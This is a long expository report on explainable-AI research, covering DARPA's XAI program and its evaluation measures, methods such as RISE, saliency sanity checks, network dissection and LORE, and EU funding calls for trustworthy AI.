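All of these studies share the weakness that an explanation can please a person, or even help them, while misdescribing the model. Suppose the bird-naming system mentions a grebe's red eye when its classifier relied on the water. A birdwatcher who reads the explanation can look for the red eye and confirm the species. The explanation does well on two of DARPA's measures, user satisfaction and better decisions, but it gives the birdwatcher a false belief about how the classifier works.

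A prediction task would expose the false belief only if it used the right photographs, such as a grebe on land or another bird on water. Gunning and Aha's mental-model measure included predictions about "new situations," so a team could have run such a test. But the framework did not require anyone to look for cases where a true explanation and a false one would lead to different predictions.

Later research has weakened the case for relying on users' opinions. Shymanski (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, cites work by Chromik and colleagues in which people rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental models, apparently because they had overestimated it at first. Shymanski also cites Buçinca and colleagues, who argued that neither people's opinions nor their performance on mental-model tests predicts well how a human and an AI system will perform together. If so, a team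 could not assume that success in the earlier links of the IHMC model would lead to success in the later ones.

*Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), a report on a seminar of specialists, recommends first establishing technically that an explanation reflects the model's decision-making, then studying the people who use it. DARPA's framework covered only the second step in any detail.

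The program's reply was that an explanation should be judged by how well it helps users. Gunning and Aha insisted on this test, though they acknowledged that an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the IHMC team's literature review, similarly defines performance by whether the system, possibly including its user, works better with the explanation than without it. By that definition, an explanation works if it helps an analyst reject more false alarms, whether or not it describes what happens inside the network. Some researchers go further. At the 2025 seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did to reach it.

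This defense works well for an analyst who can check each answer against the evidence. It is weaker for DARPA's test operator, who has to decide whether to send an autonomous vehicle on a mission it has never attempted. A false account of the vehicle's reasoning may fit every past mission and fail on the next one. DARPA had asked for explanations that convey how a system will behave, and faithfulness matters for that purpose even if the user never asks about it.

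Two of the program's studies partly addressed the problem. In the after-action review experiment, participants looked for real flaws in the system's reasoning, which misleading explanations would have made harder to find. The explanations were also unusually faithful because users saw the same tree that the system searched to choose its moves. However, the tree could not show why the system's learned functions scored one future above another. In a study by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare, radiologists looked at example images chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. Turek reported that they could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself, which suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm, including its mistakes, and were not just using the examples to make a diagnosis.

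### Few other researchers tested on people

User testing was rare when the program started. Tim Miller and colleagues looked at 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on explainable AI and found no empirical testing in any of them. If DARPA's approach had spread, later papers should include more of it.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest check of how often researchers test explanations on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which employs the researchers, did the work under a Defense Department contract. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of research publications. Only 253 had terms in the title or abstract that suggested tests with people. Three reviewers scored each of these papers and set aside 16 as off topic. Another 109 had not tested their explanations on anyone. The remaining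 128 papers, or 0.7% of the total, had.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search required a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It did not look for "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues pointed out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. In a smaller review that they cite, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences included tests with users. The two reviews sampled different kinds of papers, and the second is probably the better guide to prominent research, but both indicate that most researchers who proposed explanations did not test them on people.

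Many of the tests that took place were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Others relied on two or three experts, or only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. The field also did not settle on common measures. Timo Speith told the 2025 seminar that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI. The IHMC team's scales for satisfaction and trust are still used, and the seminar's participants cited them, but they did not become a general standard.

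The contrast between DARPA's teams and the rest of the field suggests that the requirement to test on users had an effect, but mostly on the researchers in the program. Even there, DARPA may have selected researchers who already tested on users. Its 2016 announcement gave bidders a 2015 paper by Kulesza, Burnett, Wong and Stumpf as an example of how to develop and evaluate an explanation interface. Margaret Burnett then joined the Oregon State team and helped run its user studies. She probably would have tested explanations on people without DARPA's requirement, though the contract paid for four years of that work. Her co-author Simone Stumpf was still telling colleagues in 2025 that many studies of explainable AI never involve a human user.

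## What the DARPA teams built and what later work used

The user studies tested complete systems, each with a model, a way of explaining it and an interface. Later researchers mostly adopted individual methods from them. Several of the best-known methods came from partner universities, which published them separately.

Gunning and Aha described all eleven development teams in 2019. The table combines their account with results that the program's managers listed in 2021.

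| Lead institution | Approach | Main output |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Networks with readable steps, and second networks that explain finished models | Explanations for self-driving and for answers about images; RISE, from partner Boston University |
| Charles River Analytics | Experiments on a trained model to build a causal model of it | Narrative explanations of a pedestrian detector and an Atari game player |
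| University of California, Los Angeles | Graphs that break scenes and tasks into parts, causes and goals | Dialogue system that explains video scenes and robot tasks |
| Oregon State University | Reinforcement learning with added explanation networks | Interface for reviewing a strategy game player; state machines extracted from networks |
| Palo Alto Research Center | A learning system joined to a model of human thinking | COGLE, which explains the flights of a simulated drone |
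| Carnegie Mellon University | Explainable reinforcement learning | Method for finding the training data that most influenced a behavior |
| SRI International | Networks that pick out the relevant parts of an input | Answers about images and video, with the evidence highlighted |
| Raytheon BBN | Concept labels for a network's units | EQUAS, which answers questions about images; network and GAN dissection, from partner MIT |
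| University of Texas at Dallas | Probabilistic logic models | Activity recognition in cooking videos, with a model that users can correct |
| Texas A&M University | Simple models that imitate deep ones | Interactive displays for news and social media data |
| Rutgers University | Selection of the most instructive training examples | Explanations by example for image and text models |

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), an outside review, concluded that the program largely produced post hoc explanations of deep networks' individual decisions. RISE fits that description, but dissection and state machines describe how a whole model works.

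### RISE: hiding parts of a picture

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, makes a saliency map for an image classifier using only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) tried it on a photograph of sheep in which a network had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and they suggested that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

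The method hides random parts of the picture and records how the model responds:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid and make each cell visible (1) or hidden (0) with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to slightly more than the size of the picture, smoothing the edges between cells, and crop it at a random position. The result is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel.
3. Multiply the picture by the mask, which darkens the hidden parts. Run the model and record its probability for the class of interest, such as "goldfish".
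4. Repeat with thousands of masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another.
5. Score each pixel by the model's average probability when that pixel is visible.

The formula for the importance S of a pixel λ is

S(λ) = [f(I⊙M₁)·M₁(λ) + … + f(I⊙M_N)·M_N(λ)] / (N·E[M])

Here I is the picture, Mᵢ(λ) is the visibility of pixel λ in mask i, f(I⊙Mᵢ) is the model's probability for the masked picture, N is the number of masks, and E[M] is the average visibility, here 0.5. Suppose four masks give probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "goldfish". A pixel fully visible in the first two masks and hidden in the others gets a score of (0.9 + 0.7)/(4 × 0.5), or 0.8. A pixel visible only in the last two masks gets 0.15. The first pixel is probably part of the fish, or of something else the model associates with goldfish.

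*Explaining by Removing* (2020) later included RISE in a general framework for methods that remove parts of an input. LIME belongs to the same family, but it divides a picture into patches and can only score whole patches. Petsiuk and colleagues argued that these patches may not match the regions the model uses.

They also proposed two automatic tests for saliency maps, building on earlier work.

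The **deletion** test starts with the whole picture and removes pixels in order of importance by setting them to a constant value. If the map is right, the model's probability for the class should drop quickly. The score is the area under the curve of this probability against the fraction of pixels removed, so lower is better.

The **insertion** test starts with a blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. The probability should rise quickly, so a higher score is better.

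These were the results for ResNet50, a widely used image network, on pictures from ImageNet:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from inside the network | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window, which covers one square at a time | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE came first on both tests, and again on a second network, but the comparison was uneven. LIME used 1,000 altered copies of each picture, while RISE used 8,000. The tests alter pictures in much the same way as RISE does, which may favor it. A partly erased picture can also mislead a classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that an oval patch on a plain background might look like a balloon, and they started the insertion test from a blurred picture to reduce this problem.

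Petsiuk and colleagues argued for automatic tests, which went against the program's emphasis on users. At the time, researchers often checked whether a saliency map highlighted the object that people had marked in a picture. But a network may recognize a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that highlights the road would then be correct but would score worse when compared with human markings. They also thought that measuring people's trust could not reveal what caused a model's decision, and they recommended "keeping humans out of the loop" when evaluating explanations. The DARPA-funded team thus supplied a separate measure of faithfulness, which DARPA's framework neither included nor required.

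### Saliency maps that ignore the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) used two tests to show that some saliency maps barely depend on the model they are supposed to explain. Most of the researchers worked at Google Brain, and their paper does not mention DARPA funding.

For the first test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. Each step destroyed more of what the network had learned, so a saliency map that describes the network should have changed. For the second test, they trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels. It memorized more than 95% of the labels but could only guess on new pictures. They compared its saliency maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

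Simple gradient maps, which show how much changing each pixel would affect the output, passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation also calculates gradients but discards the negative ones as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without a trained model.

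With two other methods, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, a person could still make out a bird in the maps after several layers had been given random weights, although numerical comparison showed that the positive and negative values had been scrambled. Both methods multiply a measure of sensitivity by the picture, so its shapes remain visible. An analyst who judged these maps by eye could easily mistake one from a useless network for a real explanation.

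Adebayo and colleagues tested gradient-based methods but did not test LIME or RISE. Because RISE uses only the model's outputs, its formula implies that random weights should change its maps.

Later researchers disputed part of the finding. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of the random-weight test depends on the pictures. In its tasks, each picture contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that object and passed a modified test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights, which supports the original result for those methods.

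A failure on one set of pictures is therefore a warning about a method, but the method may not fail on every task. Passing does not prove that a method is faithful either, because its map can change with the model's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. The checks are easy to run, though, and they catch an error that measuring user satisfaction would miss. The DARPA team at Raytheon BBN used Grad-CAM, one of the methods that passed.

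### Giving names to a network's units

Raytheon BBN's question-answering system was meant to justify an answer such as "bicycle" by pointing to wheels and handlebars. This required identifying which units inside its network responded to wheels. BBN's partner MIT had a method for this, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which compared units with 1,197 visual concepts, from colors and textures to whole objects.

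They first assembled a collection of pictures with labeled pixels. People had marked objects and their parts, such as wheels, and the researchers generated the color labels, such as "red", automatically. They ran a network on all the pictures and recorded where each unit was active. For each unit, they kept only the strongest 0.5% of its values across the collection, enlarged these active regions to the size of the pictures, and measured their overlap with each concept. The measure is called intersection over union:

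overlap score = pixels in both regions / pixels in at least one region

Suppose a unit is active on 1,000 pixels, 800 pixels carry the label "wheel", and 300 pixels are in both groups. The two groups together cover 1,000 + 800 − 300 = 1,500 pixels, so the score is 300/1,500, or 0.20. The actual calculation adds up these pixel counts over the whole collection.

Bau and colleagues set a low threshold, calling a unit a detector for a concept if the score was above 0.04. In this example, 70 shared pixels would have been enough, although 93% of the unit's active region would then have been outside any wheel. The researchers reported that using a different threshold changed the number of detectors in every network but not which networks had more of them.

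For units that people could interpret in the network's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, compared with 82% of the human ones, partly because the collection had few suitable names for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues tested whether individual units are meaningful. Earlier research had suggested that a random mixture of units was as easy to interpret as a single one. They rotated a layer of 256 units so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer held the same information, and adjusting the next layer could keep the network's answers identical. But the number of distinct concepts that had a unit detecting them fell by 80%. Training had apparently aligned some concepts with individual units, although it wasn't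 designed to.

### Switching units off

A unit can respond to trees without affecting the network's output. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) used causal intervention to test whether units affected the output. It studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce realistic pictures by competing with another that tries to tell them from real ones.

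They began by looking for units whose active regions matched an object in the generated pictures, such as a tree. They then forced a group of these units to zero and generated the same pictures again. In another version, they forced the units to a typical high value. If the units cause trees, the trees should disappear in the first case and appear in the second. The average causal effect is the difference between the two:

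effect = average tree area with the units on − average tree area with the units off

For example, if trees cover 30% of the picture with the units on and 5% with them off, the difference is 25 percentage points. Bau and colleagues divided this by the object's usual area to compare common objects with rare ones. If trees normally cover 10% of a picture, the effect is 2.5.

Objects usually depended on several units, and a layer of 512 units has too many possible groups to test them all. So the researchers gave every unit a setting between 0 and 1 and adjusted all the settings together to increase the effect, with a penalty that kept most of them near zero. They took the units with the highest settings as the group.

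Bau and colleagues switched off 20 of the 512 units in a network that generated images of conference rooms. Depending on which 20 they chose, this removed most of the people, most of the curtains or most of the windows. Tables and chairs were harder to remove, and usually just shrank. The effect of switching units on depended on location. Switching on the door units could add a door to a building, in a matching style, but not to the sky or a tree. Later layers evidently suppressed the change where a door made no sense, though the researchers could not explain how.

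They also repaired a network by switching off 20 units that caused visible flaws, which they found in about ten minutes of looking through sample pictures. This improved a standard measure of realism from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. In 72.4% of comparisons, human judges thought the repaired pictures looked more realistic than the originals. This experiment is much better evidence that the units matter than an overlap score alone, since it includes a control and shows a practical benefit. But the benefit is to developers who want a better image generator, and an intelligence analyst would have little use for it.

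### From image generators to language models

David Bau, lead author on both dissection papers, later edited networks' weights. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), he and his colleagues changed a rule inside an image generator so that, for example, treetops grew out of towers.

Meng, Bau and colleagues applied a similar idea to text in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They gave a language model the phrase "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completed with "Seattle", and saved its internal values. Next they added random noise to the words "Space Needle", so that the model lost the answer. They then restored the saved values one place at a time. Restoring the values in certain middle layers at the end of the name brought "Seattle" back. They treated such a layer as a store of facts and calculated a small change to its weights that made the model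 place the Space Needle in a different city, even when the prompt was reworded.

In both the dissection work and the 2022 paper, the researchers changed an internal value, observed the output, and used the result to decide what to alter. The 2022 paper lists the same Explainable AI award as the dissection work, along with funding from a second DARPA program and Open Philanthropy, a private funder. It is probably the clearest case of the program's money supporting research on the internal workings of language models, a subject not anticipated in the 2016 announcement.

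Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the results of tracing a fact's location in a model were almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. Tracing and editing can both still be useful, but a successful edit does not confirm that the researchers found where the model stores the fact. Bau now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric, an NSF-funded service for studying large models.

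### Turning a game player into a diagram

The Oregon State team worked on another kind of opaque system, a recurrent network that controls a player in a video game. The network's memory is a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Because the numbers vary continuously and have no labels, a person cannot tell what the network remembers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) converted the network into a finite-state machine, a diagram with a limited number of states, each with an action attached, and arrows that show which observation leads from one state to the next.

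The conversion has six steps:

1. Train a recurrent network to play the game.
2. Let it play, and record its memory and its internal summary of the screen at every step.
3. Train two small networks to compress these records. One turns each memory, and the other each screen summary, into a code made up only of −1, 0 and +1, and then reconstructs the original numbers as closely as possible.
4. Insert the two small networks into the player, so that all information passes through the codes. If it now plays worse, train it further to match the original player's choices.
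5. Let it play again. Treat each distinct memory code as a state and each distinct screen code as an observation, and list every transition between states.
6. Merge the states that behave identically, using a standard algorithm, and do the same for observations.

On small artificial tasks with a known answer, the method nearly always recovered the correct machine. A network that played the Atari game Pong perfectly became a machine with 373 states and 372 observations, which merging reduced to 3 states and 10 observations without lowering the score. The current observation alone determined the next state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the player did not need its memory. For Bowling, another Atari game, the machine had only one observation, which meant that the player ignored the screen and repeated a fixed series of moves, something a person watching the game would not have noticed.

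The method did not always preserve the player's skill. In Breakout, the original network scored 773 and the best machine scored 423. The machine had not learned to press the fire button after clearing the first board, because that situation was rare in the recorded games.

The small diagrams were also harder to interpret than they looked. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging had combined game situations that a person would consider quite different. They went back to the large machines and simplified them only in ways that kept the points where the next step depended on the screen.

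A large machine for Pong had one such decision point, where the choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. When Danesh and colleagues forced the machine to make the same choice every time, it still scored perfectly. They compared the machine to a driver who picks between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is an even number, which affects the driver's choice but has no strategic value.

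They ran the same test on all seven of their Atari games and could remove every decision that depended on the screen without lowering the score. So a player that seemed to react to the ball could do equally well with a memorized sequence of moves. A saliency map would have been misleading here because it might correctly highlight the ball and paddles, leading a viewer to assume wrongly that the player was tracking them.

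The finding is limited because these versions of the games ran identically every time, so a player could rely on memorized sequences. When the researchers added randomness to the Atari games, the machines became too large and disconnected to analyze easily. On a simulated moon landing with random variation, between 184 and 230 decision points remained, and the player used its observations. DARPA's test operator would face conditions more like the moon landing than an unchanging game of Pong.

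### Whom the methods served

| Work | Source | First version | Funding credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection | Bau and colleagues | April 2017 | NSF, a Defense Department fellowship, companies |
| RISE | Petsiuk and colleagues | June 2018 | Explainable AI, in part |
| Sanity checks | Adebayo and colleagues | October 2018 | No DARPA funding named |
| GAN dissection | Bau and colleagues | November 2018 | Explainable AI, NSF, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab |
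| State machines | Koul and colleagues | November 2018 | A DARPA contract, program not named |
| State machines, second study | Danesh and colleagues | June 2020 | Explainable AI and another DARPA program |

Network dissection appeared a month before the kickoff meeting for DARPA's program, so it did not originate there. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version of the first paper, credits both Explainable AI and the NSF grant that supported the first paper. The GAN paper also credits that NSF grant. DARPA helped continue and expand a line of research that NSF was already supporting, and the MIT group might well have gone on to study GANs without DARPA's money.

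The case for DARPA's influence is stronger at Oregon State. Koul and colleagues credit only DARPA in their acknowledgments, and the program's managers later listed state machines among its results. The autonomy challenge also gave the team a reason to study systems that act over time. But DARPA had not asked for state machines, and the acknowledgments don't establish whether the team would have built them anyway.

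DARPA's rules explain the complete systems much better than these methods. Oregon State's review interface, Rutgers' teaching examples and Berkeley's self-driving system that took advice all helped people judge or correct an AI system, as the announcement required. RISE meets part of that requirement. An analyst can read its maps and could use it on a purchased system whose internal workings are secret. But a map shows only why the system made a particular decision, and thousands of runs per picture are a heavy computing load for someone with a large collection to search.

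Dissection and state machines mainly served researchers. Danesh and colleagues wrote that their approach was for reinforcement learning researchers and advanced practitioners. People in the dissection experiments judged labels and the realism of pictures, but nobody measured whether dissection helped a user make a decision.

The program was meant for end users, but it probably paid for such work because DARPA accepted research on internal workings as a step toward an explanation, and because each team included machine learning researchers who published in their own field. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by program participants, still described the aim as explanations for users and not just developers. But by then the program's managers had concluded that different kinds of users need different explanations, which left more room for tools that only an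 expert could use.

### Citations and software

The program made its name familiar. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation "XAI" to 2004 but cites an earlier survey for the claim that it became popular after DARPA published a paper on the subject. That survey is from 2018, and the paper it supposedly refers to, by Gunning and Aha, is from 2019, so the survey presumably refers to an earlier DARPA document. In any case, the term's popularity is weak evidence that the program influenced methods.

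*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detection, still presents RISE and praises it for working without access to a model's internal structure. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), also a survey, describes how GAN dissection finds units and switches them on and off. These surveys show that researchers remember the methods, not that many of them use them, and most leading image generators no longer rely on GANs. The sanity checks, however, are in active use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the random-weight test to a new image classifier and reports that its saliency maps change substantially, so they pass the test.

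Some researchers want to abandon the whole approach. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for "an overdue paradigm shift" in its subtitle, though it still cites the DARPA managers' account of their program.

The XAI program's most direct legacy is software. DARPA's 2016 announcement required teams to deliver code, and the program's managers collected code, papers and lessons in a public XAI Toolkit. One team's tool for inspecting poisoned training data was also used in IARPA's TrojAI program.

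Kitware, a company that was part of the Berkeley team, maintains the toolkit's saliency package, which includes a version of RISE. The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has funded further development as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of software for testing military AI models. Its intended users are engineers who evaluate a model before others depend on it. They have more technical training than the analyst in DARPA's first example, but their job is similar to the test operator's in the second.

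## European Union funding for explainable and trustworthy AI since 2018

In April 2018, the European Commission published its strategy *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, promising more support for AI research centers and closer links between them. A month later, the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Legal scholars disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to have a particular decision explained, but some applicants for EU research funding wrote as if it did. European projects often focused on explanations for people affected by an AI system's decisions, such as rejected loan applicants, whereas DARPA had wanted explanations for the system's users.

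The EU funds explainable and trustworthy AI through multi-year framework programs. Horizon 2020 covered 2014 to 2020, and Horizon Europe covers 2021 to 2027 with a budget of €93.5 billion, according to Innovation News Network's *EU unveils €14bn Horizon Europe work programme*.

### What it takes to win

A consortium usually has 45 pages to answer the Commission's topic text, according to *How to prepare a successful proposal in Horizon Europe* (Vergara and Charbonnel, 2021). Experts then score the proposal from 0 to 5 each for excellence, impact and implementation. A proposal normally needs at least 3 on every criterion and 10 in total, and the Commission funds the highest-scoring proposals until the budget runs out.

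In 2024, the Commission offered €15 million for a topic called "Explainable and Robust AI". Consortia submitted 131 proposals, according to the official results reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* (2024). Of these, 92 passed the thresholds, and together they requested €673 million, about 45 times the budget. The Commission selected three, all with the maximum score of 15. Eleven others scored 14 or more but were not selected. When only a perfect score succeeds, excellent science cannot make up for an ordinary impact plan, so a consortium has good reason to address every sentence of the topic text, including those about industry, ethics and publicity.

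Many topics also specify a technology readiness level, a rating from 1 to 9 of how close a technology is to everyday use. At level 2 the idea has been worked out, at level 3 an experiment has shown that it can work, at level 4 the technology has passed a test in a laboratory, and at level 5 it has passed a test in a realistic setting. The 2024 projects had to start at level 2 or 3 and finish at 4 or 5. A consortium might reach level 5 by running its explanation software on a hospital's records. That would be useful evidence about the software, but the scale does not require anyone to check whether the explanations are faithful.

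The deliverables that funded projects must submit to the Commission vary widely. TAILOR, a network of research centers, had deliverables that included a *Handbook on Trustworthy AI*, due in month 22 and again in month 46. The deliverables for NL4XAI, a training network, included a website and several press releases, according to CORDIS, the Commission's public database of research projects.

The European Research Council (ERC) lets applicants choose their topic and sets no technology readiness levels. Its 2026 Advanced Grants, for established researchers, gave 319 people a total of €838 million, or about €2.6 million each, according to Eunews. The ERC has funded explainability research without issuing a call for it. Fosca Giannotti, a computer scientist in Pisa, won a grant to study explanations of AI decisions. Francesca Toni of Imperial College London won €2.5 million for work on explanations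 in health and law, as Brogan reported in *€2.5m ERC Advanced grant to make AI more accessible*.

### How "trustworthy AI" entered the calls

In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, a definition that TAILOR repeats on its website, *A Network of Research Excellence Centres*. It also listed seven requirements, including privacy, fairness, human oversight and transparency. Explainability was one part of transparency, along with keeping records of how a system was built and telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

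The guidelines were voluntary, but the Commission could write them into the conditions for research money. It called trustworthy AI "the trademark for AI 'made in Europe'" in *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, the topic that funded TAILOR. It listed explainable AI there only as an example, alongside unbiased AI, safety, reliability and verifiability. The networks had to demonstrate progress through trial applications, which they could choose themselves.

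The Commission's 2021 topic, *Verifiable robustness, energy efficiency and transparency for Trustworthy AI*, required every proposal to help AI "meet the requirements of Trustworthy AI". Applicants chose one of five research areas, including transparency, so a consortium could win funding for low-energy computing without doing any research on explanation. The Commission wanted performance indicators, demonstrators, benchmarks and progress monitoring as evidence, and it expected projects to reach technology readiness level 4 or 5. It funded nine projects under the call, according to EVENFLOW's *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster*.

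On transparency, the Commission wanted methods that increase users' understanding of AI systems, "therefore increasing trust in such systems", whereas DARPA wanted appropriate trust. Better understanding should often lower trust, as it did in the wolf and husky experiment. A consortium that took the 2021 text literally could have counted any rise in trust as a success.

By 2024, the Commission was considering generative AI, and it wrote in *Explainable and Robust AI (AI Data and Robotics Partnership) (RIA)* that explaining the outputs of such systems is "normally not possible with current explainable AI methods". It still wanted a system to explain its conclusions in a way that is "meaningful to the user", and would accept some loss of accuracy and efficiency in return, the same trade-off that DARPA had assumed in 2016. Applicants again proposed their own indicators and benchmarks, but they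 also had to contribute to a separate EU innovation challenge on explainability and robustness, the closest these calls came to a common test. The Commission did not ask them to show by experiment that users understood the system better.

### Five grants

| Project | Type of grant | EU money | Dates | Reported outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI (Giannotti) | ERC Advanced Grant | €2.5 million | October 2019 to September 2025 | About 150 publications, a software library, 14 doctoral theses |
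| NL4XAI | Doctoral training network | €494,840 for the coordinator | From October 2019 | Training for 11 researchers, work on explanations in everyday language |
| TAILOR | Network of research centers | Up to €12 million suggested in the call | September 2020 to August 2024 | Research roadmap, handbook, over 100 articles in the first 18 months |
| HumanE-AI-Net | Network of research centers | €11,996,875 | September 2020 to August 2024 | Nearly 70 short projects and 82 publications in the first 18 months |
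| SPATIAL | Collaborative project on AI in cybersecurity | €833,500 for the coordinator | September 2021 to August 2024 | Explanation software, a guidance framework, 38 papers |

Most of these details come from CORDIS. The size of Fosca Giannotti's grant comes from KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*, TAILOR's dates from VUB's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, and SPATIAL's dates from ETAG's *Security and Privacy Accountable Technology Innovations, Algorithms, and machine Learning*.

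NL4XAI is an example of a European project that combined legal and technical aims. *Making it easier for machines to explain their decisions* cites a right to explanation under EU law and proposes systems that explain themselves in ordinary language, so that people without technical training can use them. The project's researchers also promised to validate with people everything they developed, which the Commission's 2021 and 2024 topics did not require.

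### LORE: a rule and a way to change the answer

Giannotti's grant proposal, summarized in *Justifying AI decision making*, began with a story about a wealthy friend whose bank offered a credit card with a very low limit. The teller could not say why. After a long search, the friend learned that an algorithm had lowered the friend's score because a former owner of their house had bad credit.

The project's best-known method, LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), is designed for decisions of this kind. Guidotti and colleagues introduced it in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). Like LIME, LORE tests a finished model on variations of a single case. It then produces a rule that accounts for the decision and a counterfactual, a change to the case that should reverse the decision.

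Suppose a bank's model refuses an applicant who rents a home, earns $42,000 a year and owes $20,000. LORE works as follows:

1. Start with many copies of the application. Over ten rounds, keep the best ones, swap values between pairs of them and change some values at random. This is a genetic algorithm, named for its resemblance to breeding.
2. Run the process twice, once to find similar applicants whom the model refuses and once to find similar applicants whom it approves.
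3. Put the two groups together, for instance 500 refusals and 500 approvals, and fit a small decision tree that predicts the model's answers.
4. Follow the applicant's own path through the tree to get the rule.
5. Look at the paths that end in approval, and keep those with the fewest conditions that the applicant fails. These are the counterfactuals.

In steps 1 and 2, the "best" applications are those that get the desired answer from the model and stay close to the original:

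score = (1 if the model gives the desired answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − d) − (1 if the copy is unchanged, otherwise 0)

Here d is the distance from the original application. As *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) explains, it combines categories, such as renting or owning, with numbers, such as income. If h of the m features are categories, then

d = (h/m) × (share of categories that differ) + ((m − h)/m) × (scaled distance between the numbers)

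The loan application has one categorical field and two numeric ones. Suppose a made-up applicant also rents, and their income and debt are a scaled distance of 0.15 from the real applicant's. Then d is (1/3 × 0) + (2/3 × 0.15), or 0.10. In the search for approvals, this applicant scores 1.90 if the model approves and 0.90 if it refuses. A homeowner with the same income and debt has a distance of about 0.43 and scores only 1.57 if approved. The search therefore favors approved applicants who differ little from the real one.

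The tree might then look like this:

- Debt of $15,000 or less: approve.
- Debt above $15,000 and income above $50,000: approve.
- Debt above $15,000 and income of $50,000 or less: refuse.

The applicant is on the last path, so the rule is that the model refuses people who owe more than $15,000 and earn $50,000 or less. The applicant fails one condition on each of the other paths. LORE therefore reports two counterfactuals: the applicant could pay off $5,000 of debt, or earn more than $8,000 extra a year.

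The two searches matter because purely random variations might nearly all be refusals. A tree fitted to them would have little information about where refusals end and approvals begin, which is what the applicant needs to know.

*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018), an overview by LORE's developers, argued that LORE's rules are easier to follow than LIME's list of weights. It also compared LORE with Anchor, another method that produces a rule, and presented counterfactuals as LORE's addition. Readability was the developers' own judgment, but there is a practical difference, since a weight of −0.3 on debt would not tell the applicant how much to pay off.

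The explanation can still be wrong, because the rule and counterfactuals by definition have to agree with the tree, not with the bank's model. If the tree matches the model on 960 of the 1,000 made-up applicants, it is wrong about the other 40, and the applicant could pay off $5,000 and be refused again. The bank can guard against this by running the changed application through its model before sending the letter.

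LORE's explanations also depend on which features it can vary. It could have revealed the reason for the friend's low limit if the former owner's credit history was a separate input. If another company had already used that history to calculate a credit score, the rule might have shown only that the score was too low.

### What the ERC grant added

LORE's first version appeared in May 2018, more than a year before the ERC grant began. The grant helped the Pisa group continue work it had already begun, much as DARPA's money helped the MIT group that developed network dissection continue its own.

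The group used the time to extend the method. According to the project's final report, *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, one extension merges many local rules into a description of the whole model. Others explain decisions about images, time series and medical records. The last major method, ILLUME, instead starts with a general account of the model and works toward explanations of single cases. A follow-on project will turn it into a toolset with a simpler interface.

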